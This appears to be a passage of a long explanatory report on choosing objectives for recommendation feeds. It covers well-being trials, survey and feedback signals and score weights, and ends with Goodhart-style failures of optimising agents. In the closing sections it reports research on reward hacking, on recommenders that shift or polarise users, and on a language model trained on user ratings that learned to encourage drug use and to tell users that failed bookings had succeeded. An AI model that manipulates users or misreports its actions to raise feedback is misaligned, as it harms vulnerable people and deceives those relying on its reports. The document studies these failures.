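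The control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%. Most people seem to know roughly how long they will spend on these apps, which somewhat supports Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that the reflective self anticipates this use.

People vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut that time by more than a fifth.

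The apps have value even though people overuse them. The brief estimates that overuse costs about $20.3 billion a year across the United States, and cites estimates that each large platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. Both figures rely on simplifying assumptions, but they suggest that minimising use would be as crude an objective as maximising it.

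### What happens when people leave

The same experiment suggests a much smaller problem when the measure is how people felt. The people paid to cut back scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being. Those with limits scored 0.04 higher, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. The gains came mostly from better concentration, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. So roughly a third of use looks excessive by people's considered judgement, but cutting back for a few weeks barely changes how they feel. Someone writing an objective for the app could reach quite different conclusions from these data, depending on which standard they use.

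Studies in which people leave a platform also find small effects. In the trial that paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger trial, run before the 2020 US election with nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users, according to Northeastern Global News. One group deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while the control group did so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people off Facebook and 0.041 for people off Instagram.

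The Instagram result is fragile because, as Reason (2025) points out, it is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of effects the researchers tested. The exploratory breakdown attributes it to women under 25, and Business Today (2026) reports an improvement of 0.111 for women aged 18 to 24. Business Today also reports that people moved to other apps instead of spending less time on screens, so the trial partly compares one feed with another.

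Newer trials of young adults show how hard it is to get people to cut back. Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes a series of trials in which researchers asked participants to stay under 30 minutes a day. Of the 346 people who provided later data, only 10% managed it for one week. In a further trial with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders, but more than half never met it on any of the 21 days. Well-being didn't differ between the groups, but use didn't differ much either, so the trials provide little evidence about the effects of a substantial reduction. In *Digital Addiction*, by contrast, people chose their own limits and software enforced them.

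Positive results need similarly careful reading. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, researchers offered a one-week break from social media to young adults, 373 of whom had completed the first assessments. According to The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025), the researchers didn't randomly assign the break, and participants spent slightly more time on their phones during it.

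Felton (2026) observes that participants in trials of this kind quit while their friends stay, whereas critics of social media are worried about what happened when nearly everyone joined. Even a perfect trial would miss this difference, since someone who leaves alone may miss invitations and jokes that would have reached them some other way if the whole group had left. According to Deseret News (2026), most of the US college students in a sample from the 2026 World Happiness Report wished that social media platforms didn't exist but used them because other people did. Revealed preference fails here without any lapse of self-control, because each student chooses sensibly given what the others are doing, yet most of them would prefer a different outcome. Better ranking in one app can't solve that problem, and an A/B test on individual users won't detect it.

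### The charge of paternalism

A company that ranks videos by what users would want on reflection, rather than by what they watch, can be accused of paternalism. It overrides users' choices for their own good, based on an estimate of their better judgement that they never see.

Anwar and colleagues reply that their recommender tries to serve preferences that users already have but that temptation obscures, rather than imposing a moral standard. Any feed has to put something first, and ranking by clicks is also a choice, one that favours users' impulses. They suggest letting people choose at the outset between a click-ranked feed and theirs, and predict that everyone would choose theirs.

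The point about taking sides is sound, but the prediction follows from the assumption that the reflective self makes the choice. Some people might knowingly prefer the tempting feed after a long day, and they wouldn't be mistaken. The reply is also dangerous in practice, because a company that can classify any popular video as a temptation can demote whatever it dislikes and say that users secretly agree.

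The objection is much weaker when users state the preference themselves. If the woman who watched until half past eleven had told the app to stop at a quarter past ten, holding her to it would enforce her own decision. Users might still have a good reason to continue, so Allcott and colleagues also tested limits that people could extend after a delay of two, five or twenty minutes. They reasoned that temptation fades quickly, so someone who still wants another half-hour after a short wait is probably not just giving in to it.

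## Choosing the signals that stand for user welfare

A company that runs a video app can't observe a user's considered judgement of each video, so its objective has to use signals that stand in for that judgement. To rank videos the user hasn't seen, it also needs values for those signals, so it usually collects them from some users and trains a model to predict them for everyone else.

Suppose a clip of a quarrel and a bicycle repair tutorial have both reached the ranking stage. The app's value formula counts likes and comments, and the company is considering adding the predicted chance that the user would call the video worth their time:

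| Prediction | Weight | Quarrel clip | Repair tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Comment | 15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **Score from engagement** | | **0.79** | **0.21** |
| "Worth my time" | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| **Score with the survey** | | **1.39** | **1.61** |

The clip scores higher on engagement, almost entirely because people are likely to comment on it. The tutorial scores higher once the survey answer counts. Whether users are better off depends on how good the survey prediction is and on the chosen weights of 15 and 2.

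### Asking about individual videos

Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were using surveys about individual items in 2024. A platform can show these surveys to a random sample of viewers, whereas likes and comments come mostly from a small, active minority.

Survey answers are scarce, though. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou showed the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" below the video in about 0.5% of views. Users clicked on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, or fewer than 100 answers per million views. The ranking model has a separate set of parameters for these answers so that clicks and watch time don't outweigh them in training.

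Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a simpler approach, which starts with a one-question survey asking users how well a video matches their interests. A small model takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs and learns to predict the survey answer for any user and video. The value formula then uses this prediction to give a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and to demote those with a low one. According to the survey answers, the model was right about 63.2% of the videos it classed as matches, compared with 48.3% for Meta's earlier rule of thumb.

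In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. This is good evidence that a company can act on survey answers without losing engagement, but weaker evidence about welfare, because the same survey was used to train the model and measure the result. The survey question also doesn't cover regret. Someone fascinated by quarrels can truthfully answer that a clip of one matches their interests "a great deal" and still regret watching it.

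Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, correct for uneven response rates at TikTok by training a second model to predict who will respond, then weighting each answer by:

1 ÷ probability that this user answers

A survey answer from someone with a 4% chance of responding counts 25 times, and one from someone with a 1% chance counts 100 times. TikTok adds the survey predictions to its ranking score, each with its own weight. After the launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Weighting the answers this way corrects only for differences that the platform has recorded. If people too absorbed to answer feel worse about their viewing than similar people who do answer, the weighting won't correct for it.

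Small changes in a survey question's wording also affect the answers. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" quite differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" Most answers on a five-point scale are fours and fives, and "worth your time" is a low bar, so YouTube has used a scale with mostly superlative options, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company that already wants to demote some content can also try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify doing so.

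Predictions of users' survey answers can be poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Even weak predictions can help when applied across millions of rankings. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers cut views of misinformation by 12%.

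The timing of these surveys is harder to fix. They appear during or just after a video, so the woman who watched until half past eleven would have answered while she was still laughing. She might rate every clip as worth her time and still regret the evening. Some platforms therefore ask about the previous session when the user next opens the app. That answer can include regret, but it covers dozens of videos and doesn't show which ones caused it. Partnership on AI suggests paying a panel of users to answer more often, for example once a day. The company could then check whether its in-feed answers match what people think the next morning.

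Companies also use the word "satisfaction" loosely. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which reports tests on a short-video platform, lists retention, time in the app, watch time and likes as "user satisfaction metrics". An agent told to raise satisfaction in that sense would have much the same objective as one told to raise watch time.

### Negative feedback

A tap on "not interested" is easier to interpret than a minute of viewing, and it costs the company almost nothing to collect. But people use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, according to a 2022 Facebook analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Facebook still trained a model to predict dislikes and used it in ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content became 8% to 10% less common. The higher ratings are better evidence of a benefit than a fall in dislikes would have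 been, because they were separate from the signal Facebook had added to the ranking.

Negative feedback is rare partly because apps make it hard to give. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, note that TikTok puts "Not Interested" in the share menu or behind a long press. They tested the button with automated accounts that had first watched every video the feed offered on cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account. Some copies skipped videos on the topic, while others watched them and then tapped "Not Interested". Both reduced the topic's share of the feed, and tapping usually reduced it more, even though those accounts still watched the videos.

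When some of the accounts resumed watching the topic, it often dominated their feeds again. This happened less with sports betting than with cooking or fitness. Viewing alone doesn't show whether someone has changed their mind or had a lapse. If the video app is meant to follow users' considered judgement, it should keep applying an explicit "not interested" after a few later views, or ask the user which preference to follow.

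Negative feedback mostly identifies videos that people dislike while watching. It misses videos that people enjoy but watch for longer than they wanted to. Groups of users can also misuse it to push down their opponents' posts.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Rare negative feedback can also help a company interpret users' other behavior. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) develops a way to do this and applies it to Twitter's recommended notifications, which users could dismiss by tapping "See less often".

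"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" treats value as a hidden variable V, equal to 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. It aims to maximise P(V = 1 | behaviour), the probability that the user values the notification given everything the user did. Estimating this probability requires an anchor, an action whose relation to value is assumed. The paper uses "See less often" as the anchor and assumes that nobody taps it on a notification they value.

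The method makes three assumptions about the anchor. It must carry information about value whatever else the user has done. It must not cause any of the other recorded actions. Once someone has tapped it, the actions leading up to the tap, such as opening the tweet, must add no information about value.

For notifications that users saw and clicked on in the same way, the calculation then comes down to:

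P(V = 0 | behaviour) = tap rate after that behaviour ÷ tap rate for notifications of no value

Suppose users tap "See less often" on 2% of the notifications they click but don't value. If they tap it on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then they didn't value 10% of those notifications, and a reply indicates value with a probability of 0.9. If they tap it 0.5% of the time after watching a video, watching indicates value with a probability of 0.75.

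Nobody can observe the 2% directly, because V is hidden. Milli and colleagues estimate it by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assume users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They call this step a heuristic that gives a rough estimate, and it is probably the weakest part of the method.

Fitted to three days of data from millions of users, the model gave a probability of value of 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video and 0.93 after a reply. Its estimates also depended on combinations of actions. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had come in through the notification (0.91), but not if the user was already there (0.64). An ordinary value formula can't represent this dependence because it adds up separate terms.

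An earlier version of the model put most actions below the starting probability of 0.5, as if watching a video were evidence against valuing it. This happened because the model did not account for the fact that people often open a tweet before deciding they want fewer like it. A company using the method therefore needs to understand how people use its app, as well as having the data.

The anchor also determines what "value" means. In the Twitter model, lingering on a tweet for more than 12 seconds implied a 0.95 probability that the user valued it, higher than for a reply. On the video app, a similar result would favour the quarrel clip, because people rarely ask to see less of something while it is holding their attention. Milli and colleagues checked whether the model's estimates were plausible but didn't compare them with survey answers. When the concern is attention capture, a next-day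 answer such as "I wish I had skipped this" might be a better anchor, though it would be harder to collect.

### Retention and the survey that predicts it

Retention measures whether people return to the app, usually over days or months. It is easy to record, and it can reveal harm that a short test misses. Facebook once removed many of the quality terms, including those that demoted clickbait, from some users' rankings. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with post views up about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than other users, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

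Crediting a return visit to one video out of hundreds is difficult. *Save, Revisit, Retain* describes how Pinterest does this by linking users' later visits to the items they saved. Pinterest used these links in ranking and increased its active users by 0.1%.

A more basic weakness of retention as a measure of welfare is that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no good alternative (*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, 2024). In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users keep coming back until a visit is worth nothing to them, so retention can stay high while most of the benefit disappears.

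Meta has combined retention with a survey. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users straight after a recommended video how likely they were to return to the platform for similar posts. They gathered 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared the question with two others, put to separate samples, about whether the video was worth the user's time and how well it matched their interests.

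A model then predicted who would come back the next day. Using behaviour and background data alone, it was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%. Adding the "worth your time" answer left it at 78%, and the answer about interests made no significant difference either.

Meta trained a model to predict the answer about returning and adjusted the ranking score as follows:

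new score = old score + α, if p > 0.76

new score = old score − β × (0.38 − p), if p < 0.38

Here p is the predicted probability that the user would say they were likely to return, and α and β set the size of the adjustments. Videos with p between the two thresholds kept their old scores. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose 0.03%, "not interested" feedback fell 2.6%, and reported content fell 1.36%.

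A survey can predict retention without measuring welfare. When users say how likely they are to return, they are forecasting their behaviour, and people can accurately forecast behaviour they would like to change. A user who expects to be back tomorrow for more quarrels can answer "very likely" while wishing it weren't true. Allcott and colleagues' participants predicted their app use quite accurately, yet most of those who could set limits on it did so.

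Choosing between questions by how well they predict return visits can even discard the information a company needs. If "worth your time" captures people's considered judgement, and people often return to things they don't endorse, then the answers should predict return visits poorly. The question did predict them poorly in the experiment, which might mean that it measures something else worth having, or that it is too blunt, given how many people choose the top answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

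The question about returning may be partly related to welfare. Answers to it correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" when the researchers compared people's average answers within types of content, and the live test reduced complaints. But Bakhshi and colleagues say that the results don't establish longer-run value to users. The study shows that Meta has a better early sign of retention. To treat it as a sign of welfare, the company would have to check it against something like next-day regret, particularly among people who want to cut back.

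### What users ask for

A user who tells the app "fewer quarrels, more repairs" states a preference directly, so no model has to infer it. Few people use such controls, but one platform at the workshop increased participation as much as tenfold by prompting people or making a control easier to find. Defaults also have a large effect. When Instagram's owner, Meta, let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

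The company also has to decide how long to honor a user's request. Meta's "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons only temporarily change the ranking of a reel and others like it, according to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023). A temporary change suits a user in a passing mood, but not one who has decided to give something up.

Language models let users make more detailed requests. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label the basic human values that each post expresses, and lets users set how much the feed should favour each value. Users could also describe the feed they want in a sentence, though Cunningham and colleagues' participants doubted that many would do so when so few tap a button.

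Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests inferring the preferences of users who haven't stated any from the accounts they follow, or extrapolating from users who have given explicit answers. Extrapolation would give the app a prediction for every user, but people who take the trouble to adjust a feed may want different things from those who don't. Some requests also reflect the person a user would like to be, as when someone orders a serious film and never watches it.

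### Approval across opposed groups

Bridging favours items that appeal to people who usually disagree. A simple version multiplies the approval rates of two groups. A post liked by 90% of one group and 10% of the other scores 0.09, while a post liked by half of each group scores 0.25, though the average approval rate is the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020 in which comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes Sparkable, a small non-profit platform that uses bridging to rank posts.

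The largest field test used language models to predict such qualities. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to either their ordinary desktop feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit or one of five altered versions for six months around the 2024 US election. One version replaced political and social posts with posts that a language model predicted the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find valuable, interesting and engaging. Others favoured constructive language, challenged political stereotypes or added news from credible sources.

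Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, and their well-being didn't detectably change.

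The feed based on predicted cross-party approval had no significant effect on polarisation by itself, and it reduced time on X. The only feeds with a significant effect on polarisation were the one that added news and one that both promoted constructive language and demoted hostile language. So the trial gives only weak support to cross-party approval as a signal, at least when a model predicts it.

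Bridging may be good for society, but it doesn't measure whether a video was worth a particular user's time. It also requires users to be divided in a way that matters to the content, which may be true for politics but probably isn't for bicycle repair. An app that relied heavily on bridging could end up with bland videos and little room for minority views.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge a new video against a written standard before anyone has watched it. Running the model costs money, but the company doesn't have to interrupt users or wait for them to respond. In one test on news articles, the best models' top five picks overlapped by 75% with those of a panel of editors, according to *Public Service Algorithm* (2025).

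The wording of the standard can change the feed considerably. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three language models reorder YouTube's suggestions for 9,848 recorded viewing sessions. When told only to match the user's history, two of the models moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such material before. Adding instructions to broaden the range of views and demote this material greatly reduced the problem in all three. The lists made with these added instructions matched users' interests less closely than the history-only lists, but more closely than YouTube's own order. No users saw the lists, so the test can't show how people would have reacted.

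Ghasemian and colleagues also checked how well a language model could identify conspiratorial or extreme videos. It found 88% of those that human reviewers had identified, but 38% of the videos it flagged were false alarms. The two main reviewers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.44 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a model can't reliably apply a standard whose meaning is disputed.

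Language models also favour some kinds of content over others. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), news and social concerns were 27.6 percentage points more common among the posts that models chose under a neutral prompt than among those they rejected. The models also generally preferred longer and more negative posts. The company would have to test its judge for such preferences and make sure that the standard describes what users want, unlike TikTok's advertising rubric, which rewarded attention-grabbing.

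### Choosing the weights

After choosing its signals, the company still has to decide how much each one counts. In the example with the quarrel clip and the repair tutorial, the tutorial wins only if:

survey weight > (comment weight − 0.5) ÷ 10

With a comment weight of 15, the survey weight has to be above 1.45. Facebook's 2018 formula gave a long comment 30 times the weight of a like. At that level the survey weight would have to be above 2.95, so the chosen weight of 2 would rank the clip first again.

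The result also depends on how much evidence the survey model has. With little evidence, its predictions stay close to the average. If it predicts 0.45 for the clip and 0.55 for the tutorial, instead of 0.30 and 0.70, the clip wins by 1.69 to 1.31, and the tutorial would win only if the survey weight exceeded 5.8. The company therefore needs to review its weights whenever it retrains the model, even if its priorities haven't changed.

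Data can help set the weights, but only once someone has decided what the weights should achieve. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to set them even when the goal is retention. Experiments can test only a few of the possible combinations of weights, and past behaviour is misleading because heavy and light users differ in many ways. With Milli and colleagues' method, the designer doesn't have to set each weight by hand but still has to choose the anchor.

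The video app could ask a paid panel each morning whether they were glad of the previous day's viewing, then look for the weights for likes, comments and other signals that best predict a yes. People would still have to agree on the question, but they could debate it more easily than whether a comment is worth 15 likes. The first draft of the app's objective could combine predicted "worth my time" answers with a penalty for "not interested", and use retention as a check.

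| Signal | Main strength | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Survey about one video | Asks users directly and can cover a random sample | Few answers, sensitive to wording, often too early to capture regret |
| Negative feedback | Clear and cheap | Rare, and misses videos that people enjoy but later regret |
| Value inferred from an anchor | Uses all recorded behaviour without hand-set weights | Depends on strong assumptions and repeats the anchor's blind spots |
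| Retention | Can reveal slow harm | Counts habit and lack of alternatives as success |
| Survey about returning | Gives an early sign of retention | Forecasts behaviour that the user may not endorse |
| Explicit requests | States what the user wants | Few people make them, and they can go out of date |
| Approval across groups | Can favour less divisive posts | Doesn't measure value to the individual user |
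| Language-model judge | Covers new videos immediately | Makes errors, has its own preferences and depends on the written standard |

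## How an agent can raise its score without helping users

The video app's draft objective rewards predicted "worth my time" answers and penalises "not interested" taps, with retention as a check. An agent can raise this score by finding videos that users value, but also in ways that do nothing for users or leave them worse off. The company should look for these ways before it gives the agent control of the feed.

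Several of the ways an agent can raise its score without helping users are examples of Goodhart's law, named after an observation Charles Goodhart made in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant later identified four mechanisms behind the law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Picking winners from noisy scores

Suppose a video's score is its true value to the user plus an error:

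score = value + error

Suppose a video's score is the sum of its value and an error, which are independent and each follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the agent shows the highest-scoring of 100 videos, that video will have an average score of about 3.5 and an average value of about 1.8, because on average half of its score is error. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and it makes the top-scoring videos look better than they are.

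The videos with the highest predicted scores are still good, though. The top pick from a million videos has an expected value of about 3.4, so searching more videos helps. With a weaker predictor, the gains are smaller but still positive. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. Even at that correlation, if both followed bell curves, the top pick from 100 videos would be half a standard deviation better than average, and the top pick from a million would be almost one standard deviation better.

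All of this depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Under a bell curve, a score of 7 is about 200,000 times as likely to come from a value of 3.5 and an error of 3.5 as from a value of 0 and an error of 7. If errors have heavy tails, huge ones are much more common. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. Then one error in a million exceeds 1,000, and the top video out of a million usually ranks first because of an error of roughly that size, so whether its value is 3 or −3 makes almost no difference to its rank.

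| Videos searched | Winner's expected value, bell-curve errors | Winner's expected value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the longer search finds a worse video, barely better than one picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. If value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold t rises:

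average value of items scoring at least t → average value of all items

If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the same average instead grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than value, the top items with higher scores tend to have lower value, as in the table. Kwa and colleagues doubt that value and error are independent in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that dependence between value and error does not change the type of failure when both tails are light.

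To test whether real errors have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for chat assistants, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Feed scores can have much heavier tails. Under Facebook's 2018 formula, a few posts scored millions of times as high as the average one. They can hardly have been worth that much more to users, so the errors probably had heavy tails too, although nobody at Facebook measured value directly. Unlike a count of comments, a predicted chance of a "worth my time" answer can't exceed 1, which protects the app's draft objective from a single gigantic error.

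### Going past the point where more is better

A proxy can also fail when it contains no random error at all. Let x be the intensity of a video, such as how loud and fast it is, and suppose that:

value = x − x²/4

The agent's score is simply x.

| Intensity and score (x) | Value to the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 6 | −3 |

If every video already on the app has an intensity between 0 and 2, the score ranks them all correctly, and no test on past data will reveal a flaw. An agent that only chooses among those videos serves its users well, but one that makes its own videos can raise the intensity to 6, where users would have been better off watching nothing.

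This is extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* points out that the failure may be invisible while optimisation is weak, so a successful trial with a limited agent is little evidence of how a more capable one will behave. In experiments reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), training a language model against a learned reward first improved its answers and then made them worse, as judged by a separate "gold" score. The flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 may be another case, since encouragement is pleasant in small amounts but harmful in large ones, but OpenAI never isolated the cause. For feeds, the same rise and fall is an inference. The model of an impulsive and a reflective self produces a curve of that shape, but it relies on assumptions about users rather than measurements of them.

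### Raising a signal without raising value

Some signals are correlated with value but don't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of long answers, which tend to be better because informative answers need more words. If a reward model learns to score longer answers higher, the model trained on those scores will write longer answers that are no more informative. On the video app, people save a bicycle repair lesson because they expect to need it. If the agent adds "save this for later" to every caption, saves will rise but the lessons won't be any more useful. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart.

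Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games the proxy on purpose. YouTube's creators did this when they changed the length of their videos to suit the watch-time objective. The models in the 2022 experiments were too weak for such strategies, and the paper warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Agents that can write and test ranking code now have far more ways to game a proxy. The closest published case is Kuaishou's first formula for rewarding shares, saves and replays, which an agent wrote. The formula may have promoted bait, but nothing suggests that the agent intended this.

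### Leaving out things users care about

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent whose objective counts only some of the things that matter. One of their examples is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, so the attributes compete:

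revenue² + quality² + diversity² + well-being² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers tell the agent to maximise revenue plus quality. From an invented starting point, the feed might develop like this:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Agent's score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
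| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As the agent raises its score, overall value increases at first because the feed started with too little of what the score measures. Overall value then falls below its starting level while the score keeps rising.

As long as an attribute omitted from the score is above its minimum, the agent can raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and shifting the freed attention to something the score includes. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

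Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which this becomes arbitrarily costly. Pick any level of overall value, however low. An agent that keeps maximising a fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push overall value down to that level or below if:

- moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and
- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage.

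The first condition holds, for example, when each attribute adds less and less value per unit of resource as it grows, the attributes contribute separately, and none reaches a point where increasing it takes almost no resources. The second condition fails in the table, where diversity and well-being can't go below zero, so the damage stops at 14.1.

The theorem gives no timescale for the decline. It also assumes that the omitted attributes compete with the counted ones, which isn't true of every harm. When Facebook stopped rewarding the angry emoji, users saw less misinformation and were just as active as before. But the problem has already occurred in a deployed system, where Meta's agent for search suggestions made them appear more slowly because its objective didn't count the delay. The video app's draft objective omits users' sleep, the accuracy of videos and what creators will choose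 to make next, so the agent has no reason to protect any of these.

### Changing who the users are and what they want

An agent can raise its average score by driving away the least satisfied users. Suppose half of the app's users say 80% of their videos are worth their time and the other half say only 40% are, for an average of 60%. If the feed drives the second half away, the average rises to 80% and nobody is better off. The agent might also change what the remaining users want, so that they become easier to please.

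*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines this shift as a change in the data an algorithm receives, caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. The paper calls an incentive to cause such a shift "present" if the shift would improve the score, "revealed" if the training method would lead the system to learn the incentive, given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the system actually acts on it. A recommender that learns only from the immediate reaction to each video may have an incentive to change its users but no way to discover that incentive.

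In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a system repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's score but takes a full point off the next round's. They set the system to maximize only the current round's score, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the systems often learned to cooperate, giving up points now for better scores later, even though the reward was the same. Even without an outer loop, systems trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, cooperated most of the time in three of five runs.

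Krueger and colleagues also simulated a simple news feed. Seeing a topic made users more interested in it, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With the outer loop, the recommender's predictions improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The simulation makes some change inevitable, so the finding is only that the outer loop increased it. Among equally accurate recommenders, it did so only when they were right more than 60% of the time.

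YouTube's agents also choose among versions of the ranking model, partly by how each performs with live users. This could favour a version that makes its users more predictable, even if the ranking model can't plan to do so. That possibility follows from the system's structure, but YouTube hasn't reported it happening.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured the cost of changed tastes in a simulation. Their artificial users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. One recommender maximised the immediate response, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. Carroll and colleagues then valued what each one showed by three different sets of tastes:

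| Tastes used to value the content | Immediate response | Long-run engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes they would have formed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-run recommender achieved 31% more engagement, but its choices were worth nothing when judged by users' original tastes. Original tastes are a crude standard because people also change their minds for good reasons. The last row of the table is an attempt to allow for that. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which the system would act on its incentive, and they say that not every real setting will be like this.

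Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, similarly distinguish between tampering that a system could learn and tampering that it exploits. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make from the same training if recommendations never changed anyone's preferences.

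One experiment trained a recommender on five types of simulated user, with 30 political posts per session. Posts from the opposing side made users more partisan, and so more likely to click on posts from their own side. For example, if a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, 30 left-wing posts would earn 12 clicks. If showing eight right-wing posts first raised the 40% to 60% (an invented figure), the session would earn about 14. The trained system found this strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of a session working out the user's politics, the second quarter mostly showing posts from the other side, and the rest showing posts the user agreed with. It didn't do this with centrists, because it had no way to polarise them. A simple recommender that didn't try to polarise anyone earned similar rewards, so a system may tamper with users even when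 the company would gain little from it.

None of these simulations is evidence about people, since the researchers decided how the simulated users would change. Two experiments on real users show that feeds can change what people go on to choose. X's ranked feed changed whom people followed, and the experiment on digital addiction found that heavy use leads to more use later. Neither study shows that a recommender learned to cause such a change because it raised the score.

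The time horizon of an objective is hard to choose. A company needs months of data to see slow harm, but an agent scored over months can also raise its score by getting users into a habit, which an agent scored on each video separately can't easily do.

### Singling out susceptible users

An agent can raise its score without changing most users if a few respond strongly enough. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave better ratings if it encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use and told users that failed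 bookings had succeeded, despite its earlier safety training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

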